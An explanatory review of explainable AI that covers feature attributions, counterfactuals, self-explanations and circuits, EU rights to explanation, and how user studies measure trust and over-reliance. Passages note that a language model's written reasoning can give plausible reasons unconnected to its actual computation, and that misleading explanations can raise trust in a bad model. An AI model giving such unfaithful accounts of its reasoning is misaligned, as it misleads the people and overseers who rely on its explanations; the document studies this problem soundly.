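# How far users' trust in AI explanations has been tested, and why explanations of one decision disagree

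## The kinds of AI explanation and what each one claims

An AI explanation is an account of why an AI system produced a particular output. Models now make or inform decisions about credit, hiring and medical care, but many of them consist of millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built methods that supply one. Most of these methods produce post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training for models that were not designed to be readable. There are several kinds of explanation, and each amounts to a different claim about the model.

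An invented case shows the differences. A lender uses a language model, trained further on past loans, to read applications and estimate the risk of default, and it refuses anyone whose risk comes out above 25%. One applicant earns €31,000 a year, owes €14,000, missed two payments last year and has been in her job for eight months. The model puts her risk at 34%, so the lender refuses. When she asks why, the lender could give her any of these answers:

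- A feature attribution: compared with an average applicant, whose risk is 12%, her debts added 11 percentage points, the missed payments 8 and the short time in the job 5, while her income took off 2.
- A counterfactual explanation: with debts of €8,000 instead of €14,000, the model would have approved her.
- A self-explanation, in the model's own words: she has held her post for only eight months, so her income is not secure enough.
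- A circuit: a small group of components inside the network picks up mentions of missed payments and passes on a signal that pushes the risk estimate up.

All four could be true at once. They could also all be false, and she would have no way of telling from the wording.

### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. The common methods calculate these numbers differently. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation. SHAP uses a method from game theory to credit each feature with the average change in the output when it is added to different combinations of the other features. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount. Integrated Gradients compares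 the application with a reference input, here the average applicant, by adding up gradients along a path from the reference input to the application.

Before any of these methods can run, someone has to decide what it means for "debts" to be absent from an application, who the applicant is compared with, and how close an altered copy must be to count as a neighbour. The applicant never sees these choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey them across the main families of methods and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". So "debts: 11 points" means that, given the chosen reference input and treatment of missing features, debts account for 11 of the 22 points between her and the average applicant. A lender who shortens this to "it was mainly your debts" leaves out those assumptions.

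One way to refute an attribution is to show that it lacks a property its designers promise. One of these properties is completeness, which means that the numbers add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the prediction for the reference input. Another is sensitivity, which means that any feature that changes the prediction gets a non-zero number. Completeness alone is a weak check, since the lender could shuffle the four numbers among the four features and they would still sum to 22. A stronger test is to change the inputs and rerun the model. If resetting the top-ranked features to their reference values barely changes the risk estimate, while resetting the low-ranked ones changes it a lot, the ranking misdescribes the model.

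Even a sound attribution is poor advice about how to change a prediction. Sarpong and Commey separate attribution from causal analysis, which estimates how a prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen set of reference cases, and these associations are causal only under assumptions that papers rarely state. An applicant who is told "debts added 11 points" can't assume that clearing her debts will take 11 points off.

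### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the decision. To find one, a program searches for altered applications that the model would approve, usually preferring those close to the original. This kind of explanation takes less work to test than any other, because one run of the model is enough. If the stated change is from €14,000 to €8,000, a tester enters €8,000 and sees whether the model approves. If it still refuses, the explanation is false.

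A counterfactual explanation, such as telling a refused loan applicant that she would have been approved with €6,000 less debt, is easy to produce because it makes a narrow claim. One refusal has many true counterfactuals. With the same debts, a higher income might have changed the decision, and so might a clean payment record together with another year in her job. Each would give her a different idea of what went wrong, and which one she receives depends on the search settings. None of them shows how much her debts counted in the decision. The claim also applies only to the model as it stood on the day, and the lender may have replaced it by the time she reapplies. Even if the model stays the same, paying off €6,000 might mean emptying a savings account that the model also counts in her favour.

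### Self-explanations

In a self-explanation, a language model writes out reasons for its own answer. It produces this text as it produces any other, a word or part of a word at a time, and nothing in that process ensures that the text matches the computation behind the answer. Reasons written after the answer played no part in producing it, but reasons written first (called a chain of thought) can influence the answer because the model processes them while producing it.

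A reader will nevertheless take the paragraph as a report that the model refused because of the short time in the job. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, repeat a warning from Turpin's earlier experiments that such step-by-step reasoning may misstate the actual grounds for a prediction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, likewise observe that a chain of thought can give a plausible reason unconnected to the computation that produced the answer. They write for Guide Labs, which offers its own language model as the remedy, so they have an interest in finding fault with the usual methods. This objection, however, holds whether or not their model works.

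The lender can test the applicant's paragraph by changing eight months to eight years and leaving everything else the same. If the risk estimate stays at 34%, the stated reason did not affect it. The lender can also delete the missed payments, which the paragraph never mentions. If the estimate falls sharply, the paragraph omitted a factor that affected it. When the reasoning is written before the answer, the lender can also edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match.

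### Circuits

A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a network that is said to carry out a given behaviour. To find one, researchers might run the model on the real application and on a copy without the missed payments, then transfer the internal activity of one run into the other, part by part, and note which transfers shift the risk estimate. The parts that shift it, and the links between them, make up the circuit. The explanation claims that this circuit causes the behaviour. It would count against that claim if the estimate stayed just as high with the circuit switched off, or if the missed payments no longer raised the estimate when researchers kept the circuit and switched off the rest.

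Weaker findings about a model's internals can look much the same to an outsider. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activity. Madsen and colleagues note that a successful probe shows that the information can be decoded, but not whether the model uses it. A probe could find the applicant's sex in the loan model's activity even if sex had no effect on the decision. Madsen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about sparse features, the simpler components into which researchers break up a network's activity, since a component can help reconstruct the activity without causing anything.

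Circuits have two more weaknesses. First, people label the parts, and the labels can be wrong even when the circuit identifies the right parts. A part named "missed-payment detector", for example, may respond to any bad news in a file. Second, a circuit usually describes a behaviour across many inputs, so someone using it to explain this one refusal still has to show that it helped produce that refusal.

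### Faithful and plausible

All the tests above are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paragraph about job security is what a loan officer would expect to read, but it may have nothing to do with the model's computation. A faithful attribution might put most of the weight on the applicant's postcode, and many people would think the explanation was broken when it could be an accurate description of a bad model.

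*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) makes the harshest criticism of post-hoc explanations: they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind an output, so a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model rather than the model. This criticism fits LIME well, because LIME's linear formula is a second, simpler model, but it fits the other methods less well. Gradients come straight from the model, completeness formally ties an attribution to the output, and anyone with access to the lender's system can check a counterfactual on it. Leonelli proposes a design in which an explicit network of probabilities does the reasoning and the language model only translates. The case for that design does not require every post-hoc method to be equally detached from the model's reasoning.

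### Trust, reliance and what a person trusts

Trust here means a person's stated belief that they can depend on a system or an explanation. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the AI's advice. A loan officer may write on a questionnaire that she distrusts the model and still follow every refusal it recommends, because overruling it means paperwork. Over-reliance, the dangerous form, is following the AI when it is wrong, measured as a share of those cases. If the model errs on 20 files out of 100 and the officer follows it on 12 of those 20, her over-reliance is 60%. Usage varies in the literature; Atf and Lewis, for example, treat trust as confidence and predictability and leave out its emotional side.

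It also matters what the officer trusts. She can trust the model to be usually right about applicants, this decision to be right about this applicant, or the explanation to describe how the model reached the decision. She can trust one of these without trusting the others. Suppose she sees the attribution that puts most of the weight on the postcode, and has good grounds to think it faithful. She should then trust the explanation, and for that reason doubt the decision and probably the model. A fluent paragraph about job security could instead persuade her to accept a mistaken refusal.

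People can also trust a system for reasons unrelated to its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which local residents helped create a platform that showed their individual CO2 footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation had little effect on participants' trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a for-profit company. So a finding that users "trusted the AI more" with an explanation doesn't establish which of the three they trusted more, or whether it deserved that trust.

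### Why people want explanations

The field's best-known research programme took account of this problem in its goal. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, launched the Explainable AI programme in 2016 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The programme's goal, as quoted by Atf and Lewis, was to enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. A method that increased trust in both right and wrong outputs would fail to meet that goal. Atf and Lewis also take up a distinction between trust enforcement and trust empowerment. Enforcement presents selected facts so that people will trust, as a lender would by picking the most reassuring of the four answers, while empowerment gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide.

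In law, an explanation is for the person affected by the decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. She asked for an explanation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), reports that she was entitled to an explanation that enabled her to understand and challenge the decision. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg GDPR judgments from EU courts in 2025*, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her personal data were used and how. A company that claims the material contains trade secrets must give it to an authority or a court, which then weighs the competing rights.

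Leonelli, citing Edwards and Veale (2017), argues that legal rights to explanation are weak because they do not require the explanation to be faithful. The words "actually applied" in the later ruling suggest that the explanation should be faithful, but they give courts no method for checking whether it is.

The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person may ask the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, except those in point 2 (critical infrastructure). The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental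 rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer federation BEUC interprets this to mean that Article 86 never applies when the GDPR right does.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. The Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, has passed, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Credit assessment is an Annex III use, as the National Law Review notes. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the full timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry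 into force and application* does not list it among the postponed parts, so on a plain reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classes a credit model as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The amended text does not resolve this, so for now a refused applicant can rely more safely on the GDPR.

Article 86 doesn't specify a kind of explanation, and neither does the ruling as Mondaq summarises it, so the lender can choose among the four. Even within one kind, two methods often give different reasons for the same decision. Anyone judging the lender's explanation therefore needs to know whether anyone has tested how far people trust each kind and whether that trust is deserved. They also need to know whether the applicant can count on two explanations of the same refusal to agree.

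## How to measure the trust users place in an explanation

Researchers measure how far people trust an AI explanation by showing it to users and recording what they say or do. The findings depend on what kind of trust the researchers study, whether they use a questionnaire or observe behaviour, what they compare the explanation with, and which users and tasks they choose. Two teams that make different choices can accurately report opposite effects on trust for the same explanation.

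### What the user trusts

The wording of a question determines whether a study measures a user's trust in the model, in one decision or in the explanation. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts answered the question "Based on this explanation, would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?", so a yes expressed trust in the model. Participants in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) used a seven-point scale to rate statements such as "I trust the AI system's outputs", which is closer to trust in the system's decisions. Neither wording measures whether people believed the explanation described the model accurately.

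That gap matters because a false explanation can raise trust in a bad model. In *How do I fool you?*, misleading explanations raised trust in a model that experts found untrustworthy when they could see how it worked. To measure trust in the explanation itself, researchers have to ask about it directly, for instance by having the officer say how likely it is that the applicant's debts really drove the refusal. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020), a guide to designing such experiments, lists the trustworthiness participants assign to explanations as a separate item. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies, also distinguishes the core system from its explanations.

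However, asking separate questions doesn't guarantee that people will distinguish between the things being measured. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK judged an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. For each lesion, they rated their trust in the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was, but they struggled to tell the three apart.

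### Asking people

A trust scale is a questionnaire in which people rate several statements, and researchers combine the ratings into a score. Several statements are better than one because people's rating of any single statement depends heavily on its wording. Ventura and colleagues used the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS), which covers aspects such as ability, integrity and transparency. They also describe the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), whose two parts measure how well people think they understand a system and how well they think it performs.

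Some people trust any machine more than others do, so the timing of the questions matters too. Ventura and colleagues measured participants' general readiness to trust AI before introducing the system, then gave them the TAIS after the introduction and again after 15 cases. Researchers can't tell from a final score alone how much of that trust participants already had before the study.

A single score for the whole system also can't show whether users trust the right decisions. Suppose one officer rates every decision 5 out of 7, while another gives 7 to the decisions that turn out right and 3 to an equal number that turn out wrong. Both average 5, but only the second officer's trust helps her tell right decisions from wrong ones. Researchers call the match between trust and actual performance calibration, and measuring it requires case-by-case ratings and a record of which cases the AI got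 right. Ventura and colleagues had both, and they paid a bonus for accurate estimates of prediction quality so that nobody earned more by reporting high or low trust. When they told participants about the model's limitations, the effect on calibration showed up reliably only in the case-by-case ratings, so a study that used only the overall scale could have missed it.

### Counting what people do

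Researchers can count how often users follow the AI's advice, rather than ask users for their opinions. The overall rate means little by itself, because following good advice is sensible, so researchers split the cases by whether the AI was right. Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that users accept, and under-reliance is the share of right answers that they reject.

Here is an invented example. An AI system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80 of them. One group of users sees only the advice, and another sees the advice with explanations. On average, they behave like this:

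| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI when it is right (80 cases) | 64 | 72 |
| Follow the AI when it is wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 15 |
| Users' correct answers (100 cases) | 74 | 77 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 75% |

With only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice gets the case right. So users without explanations answer 64 + 10 = 74 cases correctly, and users with explanations answer 72 + 5 = 77. The vendor could truthfully advertise that explanations make people more accurate, but they also make people accept three quarters of the AI's mistakes instead of half.

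The explanations make users follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. Without explanations, users follow right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 50% of the time, a gap of 30 percentage points. With explanations, the rates are 90% and 75%, and the gap shrinks to 15 points. Users become worse at telling good advice from bad, and their accuracy rises only because most of the advice is good. Someone who always followed the AI would get 80 cases right, more than either group, but would also follow all the wrong advice, an over-reliance of 100%.

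The gain would disappear with a weaker AI. If the AI were right in only 60 cases and users kept the same habits, they would get 48 + 20 = 68 right without explanations and 54 + 10 = 64 with them. In general, if the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, explanations change the users' accuracy by 0.10*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above about 71%. Whether explanations help also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the original example, explanations stop users from rejecting good advice in 8 cases and lead them to accept bad advice in 5. If accepting bad advice does more than 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the explanations do net harm even though accuracy went up. Accuracy alone doesn't show these effects, so studies need to report over-reliance and under-reliance as well.

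A user who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone, so agreement doesn't always show reliance. Researchers can separate the two by having users answer first, then showing them the advice and counting how many change their minds. However, Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had to commit to their own judgement first relied less on wrong advice. Such an experiment may therefore understate over-reliance in an office where the recommendation is on the screen from the start.

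### Forward simulation

Users can follow a model's advice without learning anything from its explanation. Researchers test what users have learned with forward simulation, in which the user reads the explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's output. For example, a loan officer would see an application and the model's explanation, with the decision hidden, and predict whether the model refused the loan.

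Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran a large version of this test with 200 people. Participants looked at line graphs with highlighted regions, which represented the parts a simulated AI had used, and predicted whether the AI would put each graph in class A or class B. They were told the AI's answer after each prediction in 20 training rounds, but not in 20 test rounds. The graphs were artificial, so participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject. With real loan applications, an experienced loan officer might predict most refusals from the application alone, and a high score would then not measure the explanation's effect. *CoAX* (2026) addressed this problem by having participants predict the model's output first without the explanation and then with it, before seeing the model's answer. The difference between the two predictions measures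 the explanation's contribution.

Some explanations reveal the decision they explain. An officer who adds up the numbers in the refused loan applicant's attribution gets a risk above the lender's limit and correctly predicts a refusal, without knowing how the model would treat anyone else. In a harder and more informative test, she sees explanations of past cases and then predicts the model's decision on a new applicant without seeing an explanation for it.

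Forward simulation measures understanding rather than trust, but researchers can compare its scores with users' stated opinions. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings of themselves tracked how well they predicted the AI only when the explanations were fully correct. Even a good score is limited evidence of understanding, because some participants predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used.

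### Controls and placebos

To measure how explanations affect trust, a study needs a control group that sees the same advice on the same cases without explanations. If 80% of loan officers say they trust a model after reading its explanations, 80% might have said so without them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* included such a group among its five conditions and assigned each participant to only one. Separate groups require more participants, but they prevent what people learn from explanations in one condition from affecting how they behave in the next.

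A no-explanation control can show that adding an explanation had an effect, but not that the explanation's content caused it. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that this comparison is a flawed test of quality, because nearly any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy users more than none at all. Length, technical vocabulary or simply the presence of a reason could be enough to raise satisfaction.

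The remedy is a placebo explanation, an idea borrowed from medicine. It looks like an explanation but carries no information about why the model reached its decision. For the loan applicant it might read, "The model refused this application because its estimate of the risk was above the permitted level," which is true of every refusal. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared three groups of users: one received no explanations, one received placebo explanations, and one received explanations they could act on.

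*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) made its placebo differently, by pairing each case with an explanation a language model had written for another case. The swapped explanation has the same style and roughly the same length as a real one, so any difference in results should come from whether the content fits the case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the swapped one, but these differences are small enough to be chance. Confidence was slightly higher with either explanation than with none, though the increase for the swapped one fell just short of statistical significance.

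Swapped texts still contain some information. A reader may notice that the explanation mentions an income the applicant doesn't have and lose trust in the whole system, or may not notice and be misled. An empty sentence avoids both problems, but it is often shorter and blander than the real explanation, and users may react to those differences. A careful study could include both kinds of text.

A placebo group would change how to interpret the 100-case example. Suppose its members follow the AI in 71 of the 80 cases where it is right and 15 of the 20 where it is wrong. They get 71 + 5 = 76 cases right, compared with 74 with no explanation and 77 with the real one. Two of the three extra correct answers, and the entire rise in over-reliance, would then come from having any explanation, whatever its content. Without the placebo group, the vendor would attribute both changes entirely to the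 content of its explanations.

### Which users, which task, which cases

The people in a study should resemble those who will use the explanation, but often they don't. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts, and that many rely on crowd workers, who are paid to complete small online tasks. Non-experts are suitable for testing how a refused applicant will understand an explanation, but they are a weak substitute for loan officers, who know what a normal application looks like and answer to a manager. The survey recommends that researchers report participants' knowledge of the subject, AI and data analysis, with objective evidence such as years of experience or job role, because most studies record only how much people think they know.

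The task can be realistic or simplified. In a study described in AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), researchers worked with the fraud-detection company Feedzai. They had professional fraud analysts review real online purchases whose true status was on record, and compared the analysts' performance under different explanations with a baseline. Baer and colleagues instead used invented graphs and a simulated AI so that they could set exactly how correct each explanation was. Nobody can do that with a real lending model, because its true reasons are uncertain. But people have little at stake when they sort graphs into A and B, so the trust they show may not carry over to a loan or a diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) excluded studies with simulated AI, on the grounds that real models and explanation methods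 have limitations that any realistic design has to deal with.

Researchers pay too little attention to which cases they show participants. They can measure over-reliance only where the AI is wrong, and a participant who sees 8 cases from an AI that errs one time in five will usually see only one or two errors. Researchers can pool results from many participants or add more wrong cases, but participants who notice the added errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Ventura and colleagues divided the lesions in their study into five sets of 15, each with at least one example of every kind of right and wrong prediction. The set a participant received explained considerably more of the variation in their judgements than the information the researchers deliberately varied. Researchers who use a single small set of cases could therefore easily mistake a quirk of those cases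 for an effect of the explanation.

### How often researchers measure it

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, had tested their explanations on people. The team worked with a librarian to find the papers in Scopus, a large database of research papers. Only 253 had a title or abstract with terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. The team read those 253 and set 16 aside as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 109 had not tested their explanations on people. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40% of papers to have done so.

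The true share is very probably higher, because the search left out common terms for user studies. To count as possibly involving people, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study" or "participants", so the search would have missed an abstract that said only "we conducted a user study with 200 participants", a very natural way to describe such a test. It would also have missed papers that mention the test only in the body. The healthcare review, by contrast, kept papers that never mention a user study but whose results suggest that there was one. Suh and colleagues also excluded workshop papers and work in other languages. They acknowledge that their search needs refining, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

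Other counts are higher. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found user studies in 11%. That figure is approximate, because they used a language model to read the papers, and it agreed with their own answers in 88% of 25 spot checks. Even so, 11% implies nearly 70 papers with user studies from three conferences in two years, more than half the number Suh and colleagues found in a decade of literature. The figure of under 1% is therefore best read as a minimum. The higher figures come from narrower sets of papers, but even in those sets most explanation methods were not tested on people.

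A paper should test its method with users if it claims that the method helps people to understand or trust a model. A paper that offers only a faster way to calculate an attribution can reasonably leave users out. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) divides an explanation system into its technical building blocks, the material users see and how the system communicates with them, and argues for validating these separately. A user study of a bar chart tests the chart, but can't show whether the method that produced the numbers is sound.

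The user studies that do exist often have problems. In *Position*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers that included user studies. They conclude that most of these studies lack reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and that they bear little resemblance to real users and applications. Suh and colleagues noticed similar problems among their 128 papers. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many evaluations only asked people whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative.

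The two counts don't conflict, because the teams asked different questions. Suh and colleagues, who found 128 papers with human tests, started from all papers on explainable AI and asked how many test explanations on people at all. Pičulin and colleagues, who had 607 papers to work with, started from papers with user studies and asked how well the researchers had designed them. The larger number is further evidence that the keyword search missed a lot, but even if all 607 papers belonged among the 18,254, they would make up only 3.3%. Because the samples differ, multiplying the two results would not give the share of papers with a sound user study, but that share must be smaller than the share with any user study.

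People who build and apply explanations seldom test them with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Twenty said one aim was to increase trust, and four had run a user study.

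## What user studies found for each kind of explanation

In user studies, people given explanations trust AI systems slightly more and make slightly better decisions on average. Results differ greatly between studies, though, and the averages are little help in working out which kind of explanation people trust most. Experiments that vary the explanation are more informative, but very few check whether the explanations people trusted were faithful.

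### Pooled evidence on trust

In a meta-analysis, Atf and Lewis combined the results of 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Explainability is therefore associated with about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

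The paper reports this result inconsistently. Elsewhere it gives the correlation as 0.194 instead of 0.196, a trivial difference, and the test statistic as 7.68 instead of 17.13. The lower test statistic is probably a mistake, because it would need a much wider margin of error than the one printed beside it. The paper also calls the relationship weak in some passages and moderate in others, though its own scale counts correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak.

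The individual studies differ a lot. Atf and Lewis estimated that 78% of the variation between studies is not explained by chance (I-squared). Their estimate of how much the true correlation varies implies that in a new study it could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.37. A lender that adds explanations to its refusals therefore can't assume that the average correlation applies to its own applicants.

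The lender also cannot use the average to choose a kind of explanation. Thirty of the studies used methods such as SHAP and LIME, 25 used models that people can read directly, and 20 used visual techniques such as Integrated Gradients, but Atf and Lewis give no separate correlation for any of these groups. Atf and Lewis also concentrate on AI that does not generate text or images, so their result is a poor guide to explanations written by language models.

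A correlation also does not show that explanations cause trust. Atf and Lewis left out studies that did not report the main statistical indicators, such as composite reliability, which measures how well a questionnaire's items fit together. Many of the 90 studies therefore probably asked the same people to rate both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it. Someone who likes a system will tend to rate it highly on both.

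### Pooled evidence on decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 experiments on whether explanations help people decide correctly. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who worked alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received AI advice without explanations by only 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations beats a randomly chosen person without them about 53 times in 100, where 50 would be chance. The second comparison, which covered 7,706 participants, suggests that most of the benefit comes from the advice.

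Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in low-risk experiments, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

Haag also compared three types of explanation. Relative to advice alone, feature attributions improved performance by 0.11 and examples of similar cases by 0.07, while counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02. The differences between the types were not significant, and Haag concludes that type alone does not systematically affect performance. The evidence on counterfactuals is thin. Their 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could do harm or be nearly twice as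 helpful as attributions appear to be.

Haag thinks an explanation helps when it suits the task. In one medical-image experiment, people who saw why the AI had reached its classification reported less mental effort and did better than people who saw how to change it. In an investment task, however, "why" explanations changed how people weighed the information and sometimes made their decisions worse. This is a reasonable account of the mixed results, but it is Haag's interpretation, and the meta-analysis does not test it.

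These figures measure performance, so they can't show whether people trusted one type of explanation more than another. A counterfactual might leave a loan officer's accuracy unchanged and still make her much more confident in the model.

### Attributions that people see as highlights and maps

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested whether people trust faithful attributions more than unfaithful ones. They asked participants to imagine running a company's social media page and to pick out offensive tweets. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled them again with an AI system's verdicts on the screen. The analysis covered 286 people in nine groups.

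The groups differed in the classifier and the explanation they were given. The three classifiers were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time; the researchers made the worst one by training the best one on reversed labels. Some people saw only the verdict, some also saw four highlighted words that had strongly influenced it, and some saw four highlighted words chosen at random.

Papenmeier and colleagues then checked that the first set of highlights really was more faithful. They cut each tweet down to its four highlighted words and ran the classifier again. With the influential words, it repeated its original verdict at least 97% of the time. With random words it did so 72% to 77% of the time, and about 50% would be chance. Participants reported these average levels of trust on a five-point scale:

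| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy had the largest effect, and highlights never raised trust. With the best classifier, both kinds of highlight lowered trust. Faithfulness made a clear difference only with the middling classifier, where random highlights lowered trust and faithful ones did not. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect an AI system to reason as they do and lose trust when the highlighted words don't fit that expectation. Faithful highlights can also fail to fit it, because a classifier often relies on statistical patterns that make little sense to a reader.

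The researchers also counted how often people changed a correct label to match the classifier's mistake. With the 97% classifier, people did this in 36% of the possible cases when they saw faithful highlights, 17% when they saw random ones and 6% when they saw none. People who saw no explanations reported the most trust but were misled least often. Faithful explanations may therefore have increased over-reliance.

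However, the behavioural evidence is weak. Each participant saw 15 tweets, so a classifier that was right 97% of the time gave them about one chance to follow a mistake, and each group had only about 32 people. With the 76% classifier, which made three or four mistakes per person, the rates were almost identical, at 12%, 13% and 11%. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous and want other researchers to validate the measure.

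Participants' predictability ratings also cast doubt on what the trust questionnaire measured. The worst classifier always gave the opposite verdict to the best one, so the two were equally predictable. But participants rated the worst at about 2 out of 5 for predictability and the best at about 3. Their ratings seem to have depended on how often the AI agreed with them, rather than how well they could predict its verdicts.

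The experiment also made unfaithful explanations easy to reject, because random highlights often look like nonsense. A false explanation in real use may look sensible, and Papenmeier and colleagues leave open whether people would accept highlights that seem meaningful but misdescribe the model.

In a later skin-lesion experiment, Ventura and colleagues showed every participant the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score, and a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that influenced the prediction most. They made the maps with Integrated Gradients. Average trust in the predictions was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, but there was no comparison group without the map, so nobody can tell how much of that trust came from it.

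The team varied the introduction. Some participants saw examples of confident predictions, some unconfident ones, some both, and some no examples at all. A fifth group also learned that rotating or blurring a photograph slightly could change the prediction and the map a great deal. Whether the example predictions were confident or unconfident made no difference to trust. Ventura and colleagues had expected people to judge the system better as they gained experience, but found no evidence of this over the 15 cases.

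The set of cases a person received accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they selected a favorable result. But they compared trust with the AI's accuracy, not with the faithfulness of the maps, so a participant could have scored as well calibrated while believing a map that misdescribed the classifier.

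### The same content as a chart, as rules or as text

Explanations that contain the same information can differ in wording and layout. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, tested the effect of such differences with a program that recommends settings for a machine. The program uses Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good settings by trying some and modelling the results. In the experiment, 213 people adjusted a simulated egg cooker, with settings such as the egg's mass and the altitude, until it produced a perfect soft-boiled egg.

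Each participant cooked three eggs with only the program's recommended settings, and then three different eggs with an explanation as well. One third of the participants saw a bar chart, one third a list of rules, and one third a short text that GPT-4 wrote from the program's output. All three explanations showed which settings to leave alone and which to adjust. The rules and the text also gave ranges for the settings worth adjusting.

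With explanations, people cooked 344 of 639 eggs perfectly (54%), compared with 185 of 639 (29%) without them. The paper also reports average success rates of 59% and 32%. These should match the first pair because everyone cooked the same number of eggs, but the paper does not explain the difference. Trust rose slightly, from 58.6 to 61.2 on a questionnaire scored from 19 to 95, or about 0.14 points per question on a five-point scale.

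Chakraborty and colleagues always had participants cook eggs without explanations first, then with them. They varied the eggs to prevent learning, but by the second half people may still have become better at using the controls or more comfortable with the system. No group cooked all six eggs without explanations, so the effects of explanations can't be separated from those of practice.

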